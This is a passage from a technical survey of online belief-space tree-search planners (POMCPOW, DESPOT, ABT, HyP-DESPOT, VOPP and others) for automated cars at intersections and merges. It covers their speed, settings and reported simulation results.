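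In the merge, suppose the ego car measures how hard the other driver brakes, and one branch corresponds to a deceleration of 1.5 m/s². This measurement has a density of 0.4 if the driver will yield and 0.05 if not. After ten simulations have entered the branch, it may hold eight particles in which the driver yields, with a total weight of 3.2, and two in which the driver does not, with a total weight of 0.1. The probability of yielding in that branch is then 3.2 / 3.3, or about 0.97. Each further simulation that enters the branch adds a particle to its belief, so beliefs are most detailed in the branches that the search visits most.

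Designers must supply a formula for the density, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator. Sunberg and Kochenderfer consider this a mild requirement because robots commonly use such a formula to update their beliefs anyway. They also tested a variant, PFT-DPW, which stores a fixed number of weighted particles at every node. Twenty particles per node were enough in their experiments, but creating each node takes longer.

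Each planner had one second per decision. In the first task, a robot has to stop at an exact point on a line but can measure its position well only near a different point. In the second, a submarine can find its target with active sonar, but doing so alerts the target. In the third, an automated car has to make three lane changes within 1,000 metres. The table gives average rewards, taken across 1,000 simulations for the first two tasks.

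| Planner | Stopping at a point | Submarine | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 30.9 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 | 21.4 |
| POMCP with widening | −7.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 | – |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 | 36.0 |
| POMCP with discretized observations | 61.1 | 28.0 | – |

Plain widening did no better than QMDP in the first two tasks, where a good plan has to give up something to gain information. Discretizing the observations worked best when the observation was a single number but failed with the submarine's eight sonar readings. At an intersection, the positions and speeds of three other cars are nine numbers, although they vary less freely than sonar readings because the cars follow lanes.

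On the freeway, where the ego car needed no special effort to learn about other drivers, the depth and quality of the search mattered more than detailed beliefs, and DESPOT did best.

### Fixed scenarios in DESPOT

DESPOT stands for "determinized sparse partially observable tree". Before the search starts, the planner samples K scenarios, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each future step. These numbers determine the outcome of every chance event. In the merge, a driver who will yield slows if the number is below 0.8, and a driver who will not yield slows if it is below 0.1. In the scenario "yields, 0.35", the driver therefore slows every time the planner simulates waiting.

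The tree contains every sequence of actions but only the observations that occur in the K scenarios. For D decisions it has on the order of |A|ᴰ · K nodes, compared with |A|ᴰ · |O|ᴰ for the full tree. With four actions, ten observations, eight decisions and 500 scenarios, that is about 3.3 × 10⁷ instead of 6.6 × 10¹². The planner builds only part of this smaller tree, expanding the most promising parts first and stopping when time runs out.

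In DESPOT, all the scenarios that reach a node share the next action. *Vec-QMDP* instead searches a separate tree for each scenario after the first action. Ye and colleagues note that an older method, which also plans for each scenario separately, optimizes an upper bound on the value rather than the value itself. DESPOT converges to the true optimum as K, the number of sampled scenarios, grows.

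With few scenarios, a policy can score well because of which scenarios the planner happened to sample. Suppose only one of ten scenarios reaches a certain observation. If the driver in that scenario yields, the planner rates going as safe, although a driver who does not intend to yield might produce the same observation.

DESPOT counters this by subtracting a penalty for each decision point in the policy. Where a decision point adds less value than its penalty, the planner uses a simple default policy instead. In this example, going scores 11 points more than a default policy of waiting, but in only one scenario out of ten, so the average gain is 1.1. That is less than a penalty of 2 points, so the planner keeps to the default. The penalty also discourages distinctions that are real but rarely matter, so designers need to choose its size carefully.

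The number of scenarios needed, K, depends on how complicated a good policy is. Ye and colleagues proved that if a near-optimal policy has |π| decision points, a K proportional to |π| · log(|π||A||O|) is enough for a near-optimal result. A policy such as "slow down, then go if the other car turns off" has few decision points, so it should need few scenarios. In the worst case, K still has to grow exponentially. In their experiments, 500 scenarios were enough for some very large problems, and DESPOT drove an automated golf cart among pedestrians in real time.

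Like POMCP, the standard version of DESPOT separates any two simulations whose observations differ at all. It therefore tends to behave like QMDP when measurements are continuous, as its low scores in the first two tasks show.

### Reusing the tree in ABT

Adaptive Belief Tree (ABT) builds its tree much as POMCP does, with the same upper-confidence rule. It also stores every simulation as an episode, a list of the states, actions, observations and rewards along the path. Bey and colleagues explain that this lets ABT keep its tree and modify only parts of it when the model changes, whereas POMCP and DESPOT have to rebuild theirs from scratch. For example, if the ego car detects that a lane is closed, the planner has to revise only the episodes that use that lane.

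Between decisions, the planner also keeps the part of the tree that matches what happened. Hubmann uses this to continue improving a plan instead of starting over.

ABT keeps old episodes, which makes particle loss harder to repair. An ordinary particle filter regularly replaces unlikely particles with copies of likely ones, but doing so in ABT would disconnect the new particles from their stored episodes. DESPOT avoids this problem by updating the belief in a separate filter.

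Bey and colleagues show the effect with an obstacle that could be anywhere along a two-kilometre stretch of road. When the car first detected it, after 20 seconds, hardly any particles were near the obstacle's actual position, so the solver had to create new ones and recalculate the tree almost from scratch.

A hidden variable with only a few possible values causes much less trouble, because many particles share each value. Bey and colleagues list five driving planners that use ABT or POMCP, and in all of them the main hidden variable is of this kind: another driver's destination, willingness to yield or target lane, or whether a hidden car exists. Such variables work well for intersections, where each driver has only a few possible routes on the map.

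### A simple rule against POMCP at a T-junction

In 2017, Bouton and colleagues ran an early test of online search at an intersection. The ego car started from a standstill at a T-junction and turned left or right into traffic that moved in both directions. Every 0.25 seconds, the planner ran 2,000 simulations of up to 15 steps and chose one of four accelerations.

The researchers deliberately gave the planner an inaccurate model. The planner predicted the other cars' motion with the two simple models described earlier, while the simulator moved those cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which made them react to one another. An automated car faces a similar mismatch because no model describes human drivers exactly.

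The baseline for the planner was a rule based on time to collision. Under this rule, the ego car waits until every approaching car is more than 4.5 seconds away at two consecutive checks, and then goes. The researchers chose 4.5 seconds because it produced no collisions in 1,000 simulations. The comparison below also uses 1,000 simulations per case.

| | Right turn, POMCP | Right turn, rule | Left turn, POMCP | Left turn, rule |
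|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cross | 10.65 s | 10.73 s | 10.37 s | 10.77 s |
| Time other traffic spent braking | 0.37 s | 0.12 s | 0.38 s | 0.19 s |
| Collisions | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Success | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% |

On right turns, the planner was faster by less than 1%. The difference grew in heavier traffic and reached 6.12 seconds when a car arrived with a probability of 0.5 per second, where the rule often had to wait for a long gap. But in the standard traffic, the planner also made other drivers brake about three times as long as the rule did, because its reward function did not penalize making them brake.

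On left turns, the planner was 0.4 seconds faster than the simple rule, but in 1,000 runs it had two collisions and eight timeouts, while the simple rule had no failures. The difference in collisions could easily be due to chance. The difference in total failures is less likely to be, so the simple rule was the more reliable choice for left turns in this traffic.

Bouton and colleagues suspect that the inaccurate model contributed to the collisions. Its predictions of other cars' positions 2.5 seconds ahead were off by 2.15 metres on average, and it failed to predict some rapid changes in behavior. Sierra González and colleagues say more specifically that the model doesn't account for how cars react to one another, and that this may explain some of the collisions.

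The short horizon may also have contributed. The planner looks ahead fifteen steps of 0.25 seconds, or 3.75 seconds in total. In that time, a car accelerating from rest at 2 m/s² travels 14 metres. A conflict four seconds away is beyond the planner's horizon but within the rule's 4.5-second limit. The experiment did not vary the horizon, so we cannot distinguish its effect from the model's.

### Keeping two options open with ABT

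Hubmann's left turn at a T-junction, first published with colleagues in 2018, instead tests whether the planner can decide while it is still learning where the car from the left is going. The ego car slowed slightly after nine seconds and committed to pulling out after twelve. The planner did almost as well as an all-knowing one, while the open-loop planner missed the gap.

The belief tree explains the small reduction in speed. At nine seconds, the car will turn off in some of the particles at the root and go straight on in others. The simulated cars that turn off slow down for the bend, so after another second or two the two groups of particles produce different observations and enter different branches. The best continuation is to go in branches where the car turns off in most particles, and to yield in the rest.

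Holding speed would have made yielding difficult, and braking hard would have given up the chance to go. Slowing slightly kept both options open, so it had the highest average value, and the planner chose it without a rule for postponing the decision.

A second simulation used a larger intersection and three other cars with ten possible routes between them. As before, the POMDP planner stayed close to the all-knowing one, and the open-loop planner was much more cautious.

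Hubmann also found that the planner approached the intersection faster and braked less when the simulated drivers could brake for the ego car. Their deceleration, 1.5 m/s², was hand-picked, so this plan is justified only if real drivers brake about that hard.

Both simulations are single runs, and neither includes a simple gap rule like the one that did so well against POMCP.

### Solvers in later intersection planners

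ABT became a common choice for intersections. Hubmann and colleagues used it again for junctions with blocked views. Schörner and colleagues also used it for such junctions, and Bey and colleagues later applied it to roundabouts. Sierra González and colleagues list a planner by Liu and colleagues that uses DESPOT at intersections and classifies other drivers as stopping, hesitating, normal or aggressive. Sierra González and colleagues chose POMCP with progressive widening for highways.

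In *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, Kollarčík and Hanzálek examined how much computation ABT needs. In aerial recordings of a roundabout and a three-way junction, they replaced one yielding car with the ego car. The recorded cars could not react to the ego car, which matters less when the ego car has to yield. The default settings were 3,000 episodes, 300 particles and a horizon of five decisions, and they ran 50 simulations for each setting they tried.

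Most settings produced no crashes at the roundabout. Crashes became common with 500 or fewer episodes, or with 100 or fewer particles. Hubmann had observed that too little computing time makes the plans more conservative, but these results show that it can also make them dangerous. Above those thresholds, more computation hardly improved the driving.

At the three-way junction, some of the settings that caused crashes at the roundabout earned higher rewards than the safe ones. The other car at the junction always turned off, so a planner that failed to account for a possible collision lost no time and received no penalty. A test in which the potential conflict never happens can therefore favor a bad planner. The same caution applies to Hubmann's T-junction run, where the car from the left also turned off.

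Shorter time steps improved the results at the roundabout because the ego car could react sooner, but they took more computation. On a laptop, simulating about eight seconds of driving took 6 seconds with one-second steps, 10 seconds with half-second steps and 24 seconds with quarter-second steps, so only the first ran faster than real time.

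## Getting a good answer within a fraction of a second

A tree search that must return a plan within 100 to 200 milliseconds may have time for only a few thousand simulations. More time would improve the plan, but the measurements it was based on would be older when the car acts on it. At 10 m/s, the ego car travels 2 metres in 200 milliseconds. Hubmann chose the 200-millisecond limit as a compromise between plan quality and delay.

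Adding computing power improves the answer only slowly. Halving the random error of an average takes four times as many simulations, and looking one decision further ahead in a complete tree can take 40 times as many. So besides running more simulations at once, designers try to make each one more useful by improving the estimates used where the tree ends or the choice of which actions to simulate.

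### Better roll-outs

When the tree is shallow and many branches have had only one visit, a single bad roll-out can make a good action look dangerous.

Hubmann's planner therefore uses an ordinary graph search to find the best accelerations for its roll-outs. It can do this because a newly opened branch contains one particle, in which every driver's route is fixed, and the planner leaves out the random variation in how people drive, so nothing is uncertain. It searches the first three one-second steps and then holds the speed constant until the end of the horizon.

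To find out how much this helps, Hubmann compared four versions of the planner: one with no estimate beyond the end of the tree, one that held the speed constant throughout the roll-out, one with the three-step graph search, and one that continued the graph search to the horizon. In the test scene, the ego car approached at 8.6 m/s a single other car that had two possible routes, with starting probabilities of 5% and 95%. Hubmann first ran the planner until more simulations no longer changed the policy, and treated the resulting policy as correct. Hubmann then measured how often each version's first action differed from that policy's after computing for up to five seconds.

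All three kinds of roll-out made a wrong action much less likely when computing time was limited to about 500 milliseconds or less. With much more time, they did worse than using no estimate.

Hubmann attributes the reversal to pessimistic roll-outs, with the worst pessimism when the speed stays constant. Suppose the best plan from a new branch is to brake for a crossing car, which scores −500, while holding speed leads to a collision and scores −10,000. A constant-speed roll-out gives the branch a value of −10,000. Even if every later visit returns −500, the branch's average stays below that of an alternative truly worth −800 until the 32nd visit. Branches opened further down start with the same kind of error.

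Early in the search, a pessimistic roll-out estimate is better than none. Without a roll-out, the planner ignores a collision one second beyond the end of a branch and may steer towards it. After several seconds of computing, the tree extends far enough to include such collisions, and the errors in the roll-outs outweigh their benefit.

The three-step search beat the full-length one because it is faster. With four accelerations to choose from, three steps allow 64 sequences, while eight steps allow 65,536. A graph search doesn't have to try every sequence, but it runs once per simulation, thousands of times per plan. Longer roll-outs therefore leave time for fewer simulations. The planner needs many simulations to account for its uncertainty about the other car's route, because each roll-out assumes a single route.

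Hubmann's explanation fits the full-length search less well. That search plans for one known future, so it should tend to overestimate the value of a branch. Its poor results with long computing times are probably due more to the small number of simulations. The 500-millisecond mark comes from one scene with one other car. More cars would slow down every simulation and could shift that mark. But Hubmann's limit of 200 milliseconds is well within the range where roll-outs helped.

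### Learned values and policies

The planner discards each roll-out after use, even though it will face similar situations many times. A neural network can instead learn in advance through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error in simulation. If its input is the belief, the network can learn to act differently when a driver will yield with probability 0.5 than when the driver will certainly yield. The value it learns can also include the benefit of gathering information, which QMDP leaves out.

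Fischer, Bührle and colleagues trained such a network for a simulated merge in their 2022 paper *Guiding Belief Space Planning with Learned Models for Interactive Merging*. The planner, developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes the belief with 15 numbers: the ego car's position, speed and acceleration, and the position, speed and estimated willingness to cooperate of each of the four most relevant cars. A small network with layers of 64 and 32 nodes uses these numbers to estimate the value Q(b, a) of each action. It trained for three million steps, all in moderate traffic.

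The network can guide a tree search in several ways. The planner can follow the learned policy during roll-outs, or skip the roll-out and use the network's value for the new belief. It can also use the network's estimates as starting values for untried actions. Finally, it can use the learned policy to decide which actions deserve more simulations, by choosing the action with the highest value of

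Q(b, a) + c · π(b, a) · √N(b) / (1 + N(b, a))

where π(b, a) is the probability that the learned policy assigns to action a, and N counts simulations as before. The chess and Go program AlphaZero uses a similar rule. Fischer and colleagues' network outputs values, so they convert these to probabilities by making π(b, a) proportional to exp(Q(b, a)).

Suppose the network assigns a value of 60 to going and 58 to waiting, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. After 50 simulations of each action, with the researchers' setting of c = 50, the bonus is 8.6 for going and 1.2 for waiting. The search will simulate going more often unless the simulated results for waiting are at least 7.4 points better. The bonus shrinks as the number of simulations grows, so a wrong network can skew the search early on but has less influence later.

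Each planner had one second per decision and made 1,000 runs in each kind of traffic. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, followed by the percentage in which the car failed to merge within 100 seconds.

| Planner | Moderate traffic | Dense traffic | Fast traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone, no search | 0.1 / 0.0 | 2.9 / 0.3 | 2.5 / 0.0 |
| Search, random roll-outs | 3.7 / 4.7 | 3.0 / 0.1 | 4.7 / 2.9 |
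| Search, no value beyond the tree | 0.5 / 79.2 | 0.0 / 79.8 | 0.3 / 79.9 |
| Search, learned policy in roll-outs | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 0.0 |
| Search, learned value of new beliefs only | 0.2 / 24.2 | 0.0 / 22.2 | 0.0 / 57.4 |
| The same, plus learned starting values | 0.6 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| The same, plus learned action probabilities | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 |

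In moderate traffic, adding the search did not improve on the network alone. The network was slightly faster by itself and collided once, while the best combination collided twice. The search helped in traffic the network had not trained on, such as dense traffic, where the network alone collided in 29 of 1,000 runs and the best combination in two. The combination averaged 22.3 steps per successful merge, versus 20.0 for the network alone, so it did not avoid collisions simply by waiting.

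Following the learned policy in roll-outs was also fairly safe, but the merge took 36.5 steps. Fischer and colleagues point out that evaluating a small network is faster than simulating a roll-out, which leaves time for more simulations. Their one-second limit is still five to ten times longer than the limit considered here. The test also favored the search because the planner measured positions and speeds exactly and simulated other drivers with the same model as the test traffic. However, the planner simplified that model by treating drivers as either willing or unwilling to cooperate.

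### Stopping the search early in HyPlan

*HyPlan*, published in October 2025, uses a network mainly to decide when the search can stop. A separate path planner sets the steering, and a version of DESPOT chooses whether to accelerate, hold speed or slow down. The network receives a picture of the scene showing the ego car's planned path and other road users' predicted paths, and estimates the value of the belief.

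DESPOT stops exploring a branch once its upper and lower bounds are close. HyPlan takes the network's estimate μ as the upper bound and calculates the lower bound as

L = (1 − φ) · L₀ + φ · μ

where L₀ is a simple pessimistic estimate based on the time until a collision, and φ is the network's confidence, from 0 to 1. To measure φ, HyPlan runs the network ten times, each time with different randomly chosen parts switched off. If the ten answers are similar, confidence is high. With L₀ = −100 and μ = 10, a confidence of 0.9 gives a lower bound of −1 and a gap of 11, and the search may stop there. A confidence of 0.2 gives −78 and a gap of 88, so the search continues.

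These are not true bounds, because the network can be wrong. If it confidently assigns a high value to a situation that leads to a crash, the search stops before finding the crash. HyPlan reduces this risk by comparing the network's estimates with actual results in a separate set of scenes and correcting the network's confidence accordingly.

The test set, CARLA-CTS2, contains about 23,000 simulated scenes in which a pedestrian crosses the road, sometimes from behind a parked car. The scenes are based on nine scenarios that a German accident study identified as the most critical, which helps explain the high crash rates below. LEADER and HyLEAP are earlier planners that also combine learning with search.

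| Planner | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without learning | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| Network alone | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| HyLEAP | 13.3% | 13.4% | 16.5 s | 226 ms |
| LEADER | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

HyPlan cut computing time by about a third compared with the search without learning. Its trees had 16 belief nodes on average instead of 543, and reached a depth of about two decisions instead of nine. Computing time fell much less than tree size because evaluating the network took 117 of the 150 milliseconds spent on planning, so a faster network would now help more than a faster search.

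The safety gain is harder to attribute to better planning. HyPlan's crash rate was almost the same as LEADER's. It had far fewer near misses but was also the slowest to reach the goal, so some of the improvement may come from driving more cautiously. HyPlan was at its safest and slowest with the confidence correction on and early stopping off. With early stopping but no correction, it was at its fastest and least safe, because an overconfident network ended the search too soon.

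### Dividing the work between processor and graphics card

A graphics card can run thousands of simulations at once, but it is poorly suited to building a search tree. Each of its threads is slow, and fetching a number from its main memory takes roughly 400 to 800 clock cycles, compared with about 15 on an ordinary processor. The card is efficient when many threads do the same calculation on different data, but a tree search keeps jumping between branches of different lengths.

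*HyP-DESPOT* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2018) therefore splits the work between the processor and the graphics card. Several processor threads search one shared DESPOT tree. A bonus for rarely tried actions spreads the threads over the tree, and each thread temporarily lowers the priority of the observation branch it is exploring to steer the others to different branches. When a thread reaches the end of a branch, the graphics card simulates every action in every scenario there and runs the roll-outs. The processor then adds the new nodes and updates the bounds.

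The HyP-DESPOT paper measured speed by the size of the tree built in the same time. HyP-DESPOT's tree was 344 times as large as DESPOT's when a robot had to cross a partly unknown map, and 297 times as large when two robots had to find valuable rocks. For a car driving through a crowd, with 0.1 seconds per decision, the factor was only 15.4. A complete tree with 40 branches per decision needs about 40 times as many nodes to look one decision further ahead, so 15 times as many would not be enough.

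The extra computation still helped, because the planner could evaluate 1,000 scenarios instead of 100. The collision rate fell from 0.0018 to 0.0006 and the car slowed down less often, but it covered about 20% less distance. The researchers also tested the method on a real vehicle among pedestrians on a campus, where it drove at up to 1 m/s and replanned about three times per second.

### Why different reactions slow the hardware down

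The speedup in the crowd was small because the graphics card runs threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction at the same time. Suppose that in 16 of 32 scenarios a driver yields, so the simulation must calculate braking and a new gap, while in the other 16 the driver continues. The card calculates the two cases one after the other, and half the threads wait each time. If both cases take equally long, this part of the simulation takes twice as long as it would if all the drivers behaved the same way.

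The tree search makes this worse by separating scenarios that produce different observations. If 1,000 scenarios divide evenly among ten observations at each step, each branch has 100 scenarios after one step and ten after two. A set of 32 threads simulating a ten-scenario branch leaves 22 threads idle. The crowd task had more than 10¹¹² possible observations, so its scenarios separated very quickly.

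Cai and colleagues recovered some of the loss by simulating the car and the individual pedestrians on separate threads within each step, so the speedup grew as they included more pedestrians. *Vec-QMDP* avoids the separation by relying on the QMDP assumption. A full POMDP planner at an intersection can't easily avoid the problem, because its plan has to branch on whether the other driver yields.

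### The whole tree on the graphics card

HyP-DESPOT's processor threads also have to coordinate, because each needs up-to-date values from the others before it can pick the best action. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, October 2025) removes this dependence with a planner called VOPP. VOPP uses the kind of objective described earlier for sampled macro-actions, with an average in place of the maximum. It keeps a probability for each action at each belief, so thousands of simulations can draw their actions at once without waiting for one another.

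VOPP stores the tree in three arrays. One lists the beliefs, each with the action and observation that led to it. Another lists the actions tried, with their total rewards and visit counts. The third holds a preference score for every action at every belief, which VOPP uses to calculate the probability of choosing that action. In each round, up to 60,000 simulations start at the current belief and move down the tree together, one level at a time. VOPP then updates the scores level by level from the bottom up, and the next round goes one level deeper. The updated scores gradually make better actions more likely to be chosen, which reduces the error from replacing the maximum with an average.

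The table compares the average total reward on two of the tasks from the HyP-DESPOT paper. Both planners ran on the same laptop.

| Task and planner | 0.01 s per decision | 0.05 s | 0.1 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly unknown map, VOPP | 8.8 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| Partly unknown map, HyP-DESPOT | 3.1 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Two robots and rocks, VOPP | 31.1 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Two robots and rocks, HyP-DESPOT | 14.3 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 47.9 |

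In both tasks, VOPP did better with 0.05 seconds of planning than HyP-DESPOT did with one second, so it was at least 20 times as efficient. It also beat ordinary DESPOT on the rock task with a thousandth of the planning time.

Both benchmarks use small grids rather than road scenes, with at most nine possible observations, so many simulations stay in the same branch. The comparison left out the crowd-driving task, where HyP-DESPOT had gained least. In a third test, which was closer to a traffic problem, a robot had to cross a hall with 300 people, each of whom was either shy and moved away from it or curious and approached. The robot inferred which kind of people were around it and reached the far side in all 250 runs, although it bumped into someone 0.8 times per run when everyone was curious. It had up to one second per decision, and the test did not include another planner.

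VOPP also requires a simulation model that processes whole arrays of states at once. To simulate a choice between yielding and going, such a model commonly calculates both outcomes for every driver and keeps the one that applies. This way the threads do not have to wait for each other, but the planner still spends time on both calculations. Continuous measurements are also difficult to handle, because VOPP in its original form needs a fixed, finite set of observations.

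*VOiLA* (Hoerger, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second difficulty by adding progressive widening, and replaces the hand-written simulation model with a learned one. The researchers first train diffusion models, which produce a sample by removing noise in many small steps. These models can represent complicated movements but are too slow for planning, so the researchers train smaller networks to reproduce their output in a single step. In one task, this raised the number of simulated movements per second from about 8,200 to 860,000, and the number of simulated observations per second from 18,000 to 1.2 million. If generating samples took up all the planning time, a 200-millisecond limit would allow about 12,500 simulations looking eight steps ahead with the small networks, but only about 140 with the diffusion models.

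A similar model trained on recorded traffic could replace the Intelligent Driver Model, but VOiLA has not been tested on driving. Researchers tested it on a simple positioning problem and on walking robots, with 1 to 1.5 seconds of planning per decision. It learned from 50,000 simulated steps, and a physical robot then found a hidden object in all ten runs. Predicting human drivers would be a different problem, because a simulator can show how real people respond to a merging car only if someone has already modeled those responses.

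### Choosing the settings

A planner with good roll-outs and fast hardware can still fail if its settings are wrong. In *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, Kollarčík and Hanzálek varied the settings of an ABT planner, individually or in combination, to find the values below which driving became unsafe. They found thresholds for the planning horizon and the exploration constant c, in addition to the minimum numbers of episodes and particles described earlier.

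At the roundabout, a horizon of only one decision led to frequent crashes with time steps of half a second or less. Two decisions were enough. The planner also used a three-step look-ahead to estimate what would happen after the horizon, so it always looked somewhat further ahead than the horizon itself. A single decision covers more time when the steps are longer, which probably explains why a one-decision horizon caused less trouble with one-second steps.

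Crashes were also common when c was below 10,000, mainly with one-second steps. With a collision penalty of 10,000, a smaller bonus can let the search abandon an action after one bad result. Raising c does not add computing time, so a higher value does little harm up to a point. But c can be too large, as in the fog tests by Bey and colleagues.

Using more episodes and particles takes much more time for little benefit. When Kollarčík and Hanzálek raised the defaults to 10,000 episodes and 2,000 particles, computing time more than doubled with one-second steps and rose almost fivefold with quarter-second steps.

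Even with the default settings, each decision took about 0.75 seconds on a laptop, using one-second steps. If the time falls in proportion to the number of episodes, a 200-millisecond limit would allow about 800 episodes. That is not much above the 500 at which crashes became common at the roundabout, and a busier junction could easily need more than 800.

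## Merging into a lane when other drivers may not yield

Running more simulations does not help if they all leave out how other drivers respond to the ego car. This response matters in a dense merge, where the behavior of the driver behind a gap depends partly on what the ego car does first. At a crossing, the other driver has usually chosen a route already, and the ego car can wait to find out which one.

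The lane may end, so the ego car cannot wait indefinitely. Hubmann's merging planner deducts 600 points for every second the car spends outside the target lane and adds a penalty that grows from 0 to 1,000 over the last 50 metres of a lane that ends. At 10 m/s, the car covers those 50 metres in five seconds.

The planner usually has to choose steering and speed together, as in any lane change. But if a ramp joins the main lane at one fixed point, the map determines where the cars meet, so the planner only has to choose the speed.

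### Why a planner that ignores the response freezes

With the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) settings in Hubmann's planner, a driver following at a steady 5 m/s wants a gap of about 4.5 metres. A four-metre car that needs the same gap ahead and behind takes up 13 metres, so if the cars in a lane are 4.5 metres apart, a driver has to open another 8.5 metres to let it in. A driver who slows by 1 m/s needs 8.5 seconds to do that. If the planner predicts that every driver will hold their speed, no such gap appears in its simulations, and its best plan is to wait.

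In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) simulated merges in which other drivers might not yield. The ego car had 50 seconds to merge into a 150-metre lane with 10 to 14 cars, which drove at about 5 m/s with some gaps shorter than two metres. Of the planners tested, a tree search that assumed nobody would yield took the longest to merge and ran out of time most often.

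It was cautious but still unsafe, colliding in well over 1% of runs, probably because its predictions were wrong whenever a driver slowed down. Assuming that everyone would yield made the ego car faster, but it also collided in well over 1% of runs.

Training can also cause freezing. When Bouton and colleagues trained a neural network directly in dense traffic, it learned to keep the car still. The network lost one point for a collision and gained one for a completed merge, so standing still, which scored zero, beat any strategy that crashed more often than it succeeded. They solved this by training the network in lighter traffic first.

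### A hidden label for each driver

The planner that Hubmann and colleagues first published in 2018 gives each driver the hidden yielding label described earlier, m (1 for yes, 0 for no). The rest of the state is every car's lane, speed and distance along the lane, and the ego car's sideways position. The planner assumes that these are measured exactly and that other cars stay in their lanes.

Every second, the ego car chooses an acceleration of −1, 0 or 1 m/s² and whether to move left, move right or keep its sideways position. The nine combinations allow about 3.5 billion sequences over the ten-second horizon. The sideways speed is 0.17 times the forward speed, up to 0.5 m/s, so a stationary car cannot move sideways. At 0.5 m/s, the middle of the car takes 3.5 seconds to move from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane to its edge. During that time, the ego car can observe the other driver and still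 abandon the merge.

A friendly driver does not yield to every attempt. The planner estimates the probability of yielding as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·f))

where f lists the size of the gap, the ego car's position in it, and the speeds of the cars involved. The weights θ come from recorded lane changes. In the planner's simulations, a driver treats the ego car as the car ahead only if m = 1 and P is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold makes the ego car less aggressive.

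In the model, friendly and unfriendly drivers behave the same when P is below the threshold, so the ego car has to move up beside a gap to learn anything about m.

The yielding model classified 84.3% of the test cases correctly. Drivers yielded in 74% of the training examples. If the test data had the same mix, the model was only about 10 percentage points more accurate than always predicting that the driver yields.

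Hubmann solved the problem with ABT and examined one plan in detail, for a target lane with two cars in it. The planner predicted that observations within the first second would show whether the rear driver would yield. The plan was to merge between the two cars if that driver yielded and behind both if not. The planner predicted no new information about the front driver, because the merging car would never approach the gap ahead of the front car. An open-loop planner with the same starting belief planned from the outset to merge behind both cars.

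A longer simulation had four cars in the target lane and no gap large enough to merge into. From two to six seconds into the run, the ego car drove beside the gap ahead of the third car, whose driver did not slow down. It then dropped back to the gap ahead of the fourth car. That driver braked at ten seconds, and the ego car changed lanes one second later.

Many earlier systems used separate stages to choose a gap, approach it and merge. Here a single optimization produced the whole sequence, including the abandoned attempt. The simulated drivers followed a rule-based system instead of the IDM that the planner used to predict them, so the planner's model was not exactly right. This was a single run, and the thesis gives no success or collision rates for merging.

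### A cooperation level tracked by a particle filter

A yes-or-no label cannot describe a driver who makes room only for a car that is clearly ahead. Bouton and colleagues extended the IDM with a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. The driver on the main lane compares how long each car will take to reach the merge point and yields if

time for the ego car < c × time for the driver's own car

Suppose the other driver is four seconds from the merge point. With c = 1, the driver yields if the ego car will arrive in less than four seconds. With c = 0.5, the ego car has to arrive in less than two seconds, and with c = 0, the driver ignores the ego car until it is in the lane.

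In *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022) estimated c while the ego car was merging. Their state contains the position, speed, acceleration and heading of the ego car and the cars ahead of and behind the gap, plus the rear driver's c. Each action sets the ego car's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, to a value between −0.6 and 0.6 m/s³. They used POMCPOW as the solver.

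A particle filter tracks c. It starts with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, predicts the rear car's next position for each value, and keeps more copies of the values that gave accurate predictions. It then shifts each copy by −0.05, 0 or 0.05 so that they do not all become identical.

The planner cannot determine c exactly from a driver's behavior. If the ego car is three seconds from the merge point and the other driver is four seconds away, a driver who yields must have a c above 0.75, but drivers with a c of 0.8 or 1 would behave the same way. This matters little because the planner only needs to predict how the driver will react to the moves it is considering.

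Kruse and colleagues ran each planner 500 times in a detailed driving simulator. Half the runs had a driver with c = 1 and half a driver with c = 0. The reward function subtracted 100 points whenever the ego car and the rear car came within 15 metres of each other, which the researchers treated as a sign of hard braking. The table gives the percentage of runs with hard braking.

| Assumption about the rear driver | Driver yields | Driver does not yield |
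|---|---|---|
| Cooperation level learned during the merge | 0% | 0% |
| Never yields | 0% | 0% |
| Always yields | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| Not considered; ego car follows a randomized IDM | 4.0% | 100% |

Wrongly expecting a driver to yield was dangerous. Learning the driver's cooperation level prevented this, as did assuming that the driver never yields. With cooperative drivers, assuming they never yield even led to faster merges, because the ego car accelerated into the space ahead.

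Learning c therefore showed no benefit in this test, probably because the ego car always started ahead of the rear driver and had room to speed up. In the dense traffic that Bouton and colleagues studied, the same assumption led to the most time-outs. Estimating cooperation should matter most where the ego car cannot merge unless another driver yields.

### Learned predictions inside the tree search

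*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to learn how drivers react. The hidden part of the state contains each driver's IDM settings and two weights for how much attention the driver gives to the car ahead and to the ego car. The driver's acceleration is the weighted sum of the reactions to these two cars, so a driver can respond partly to the ego car.

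The network condenses everything the ego car has observed about a driver into a few numbers, then outputs a probability distribution over the driver's hidden settings. The planner samples from this distribution instead of using the particles of an ordinary belief tree, and the network updates the distribution along each branch of the search.

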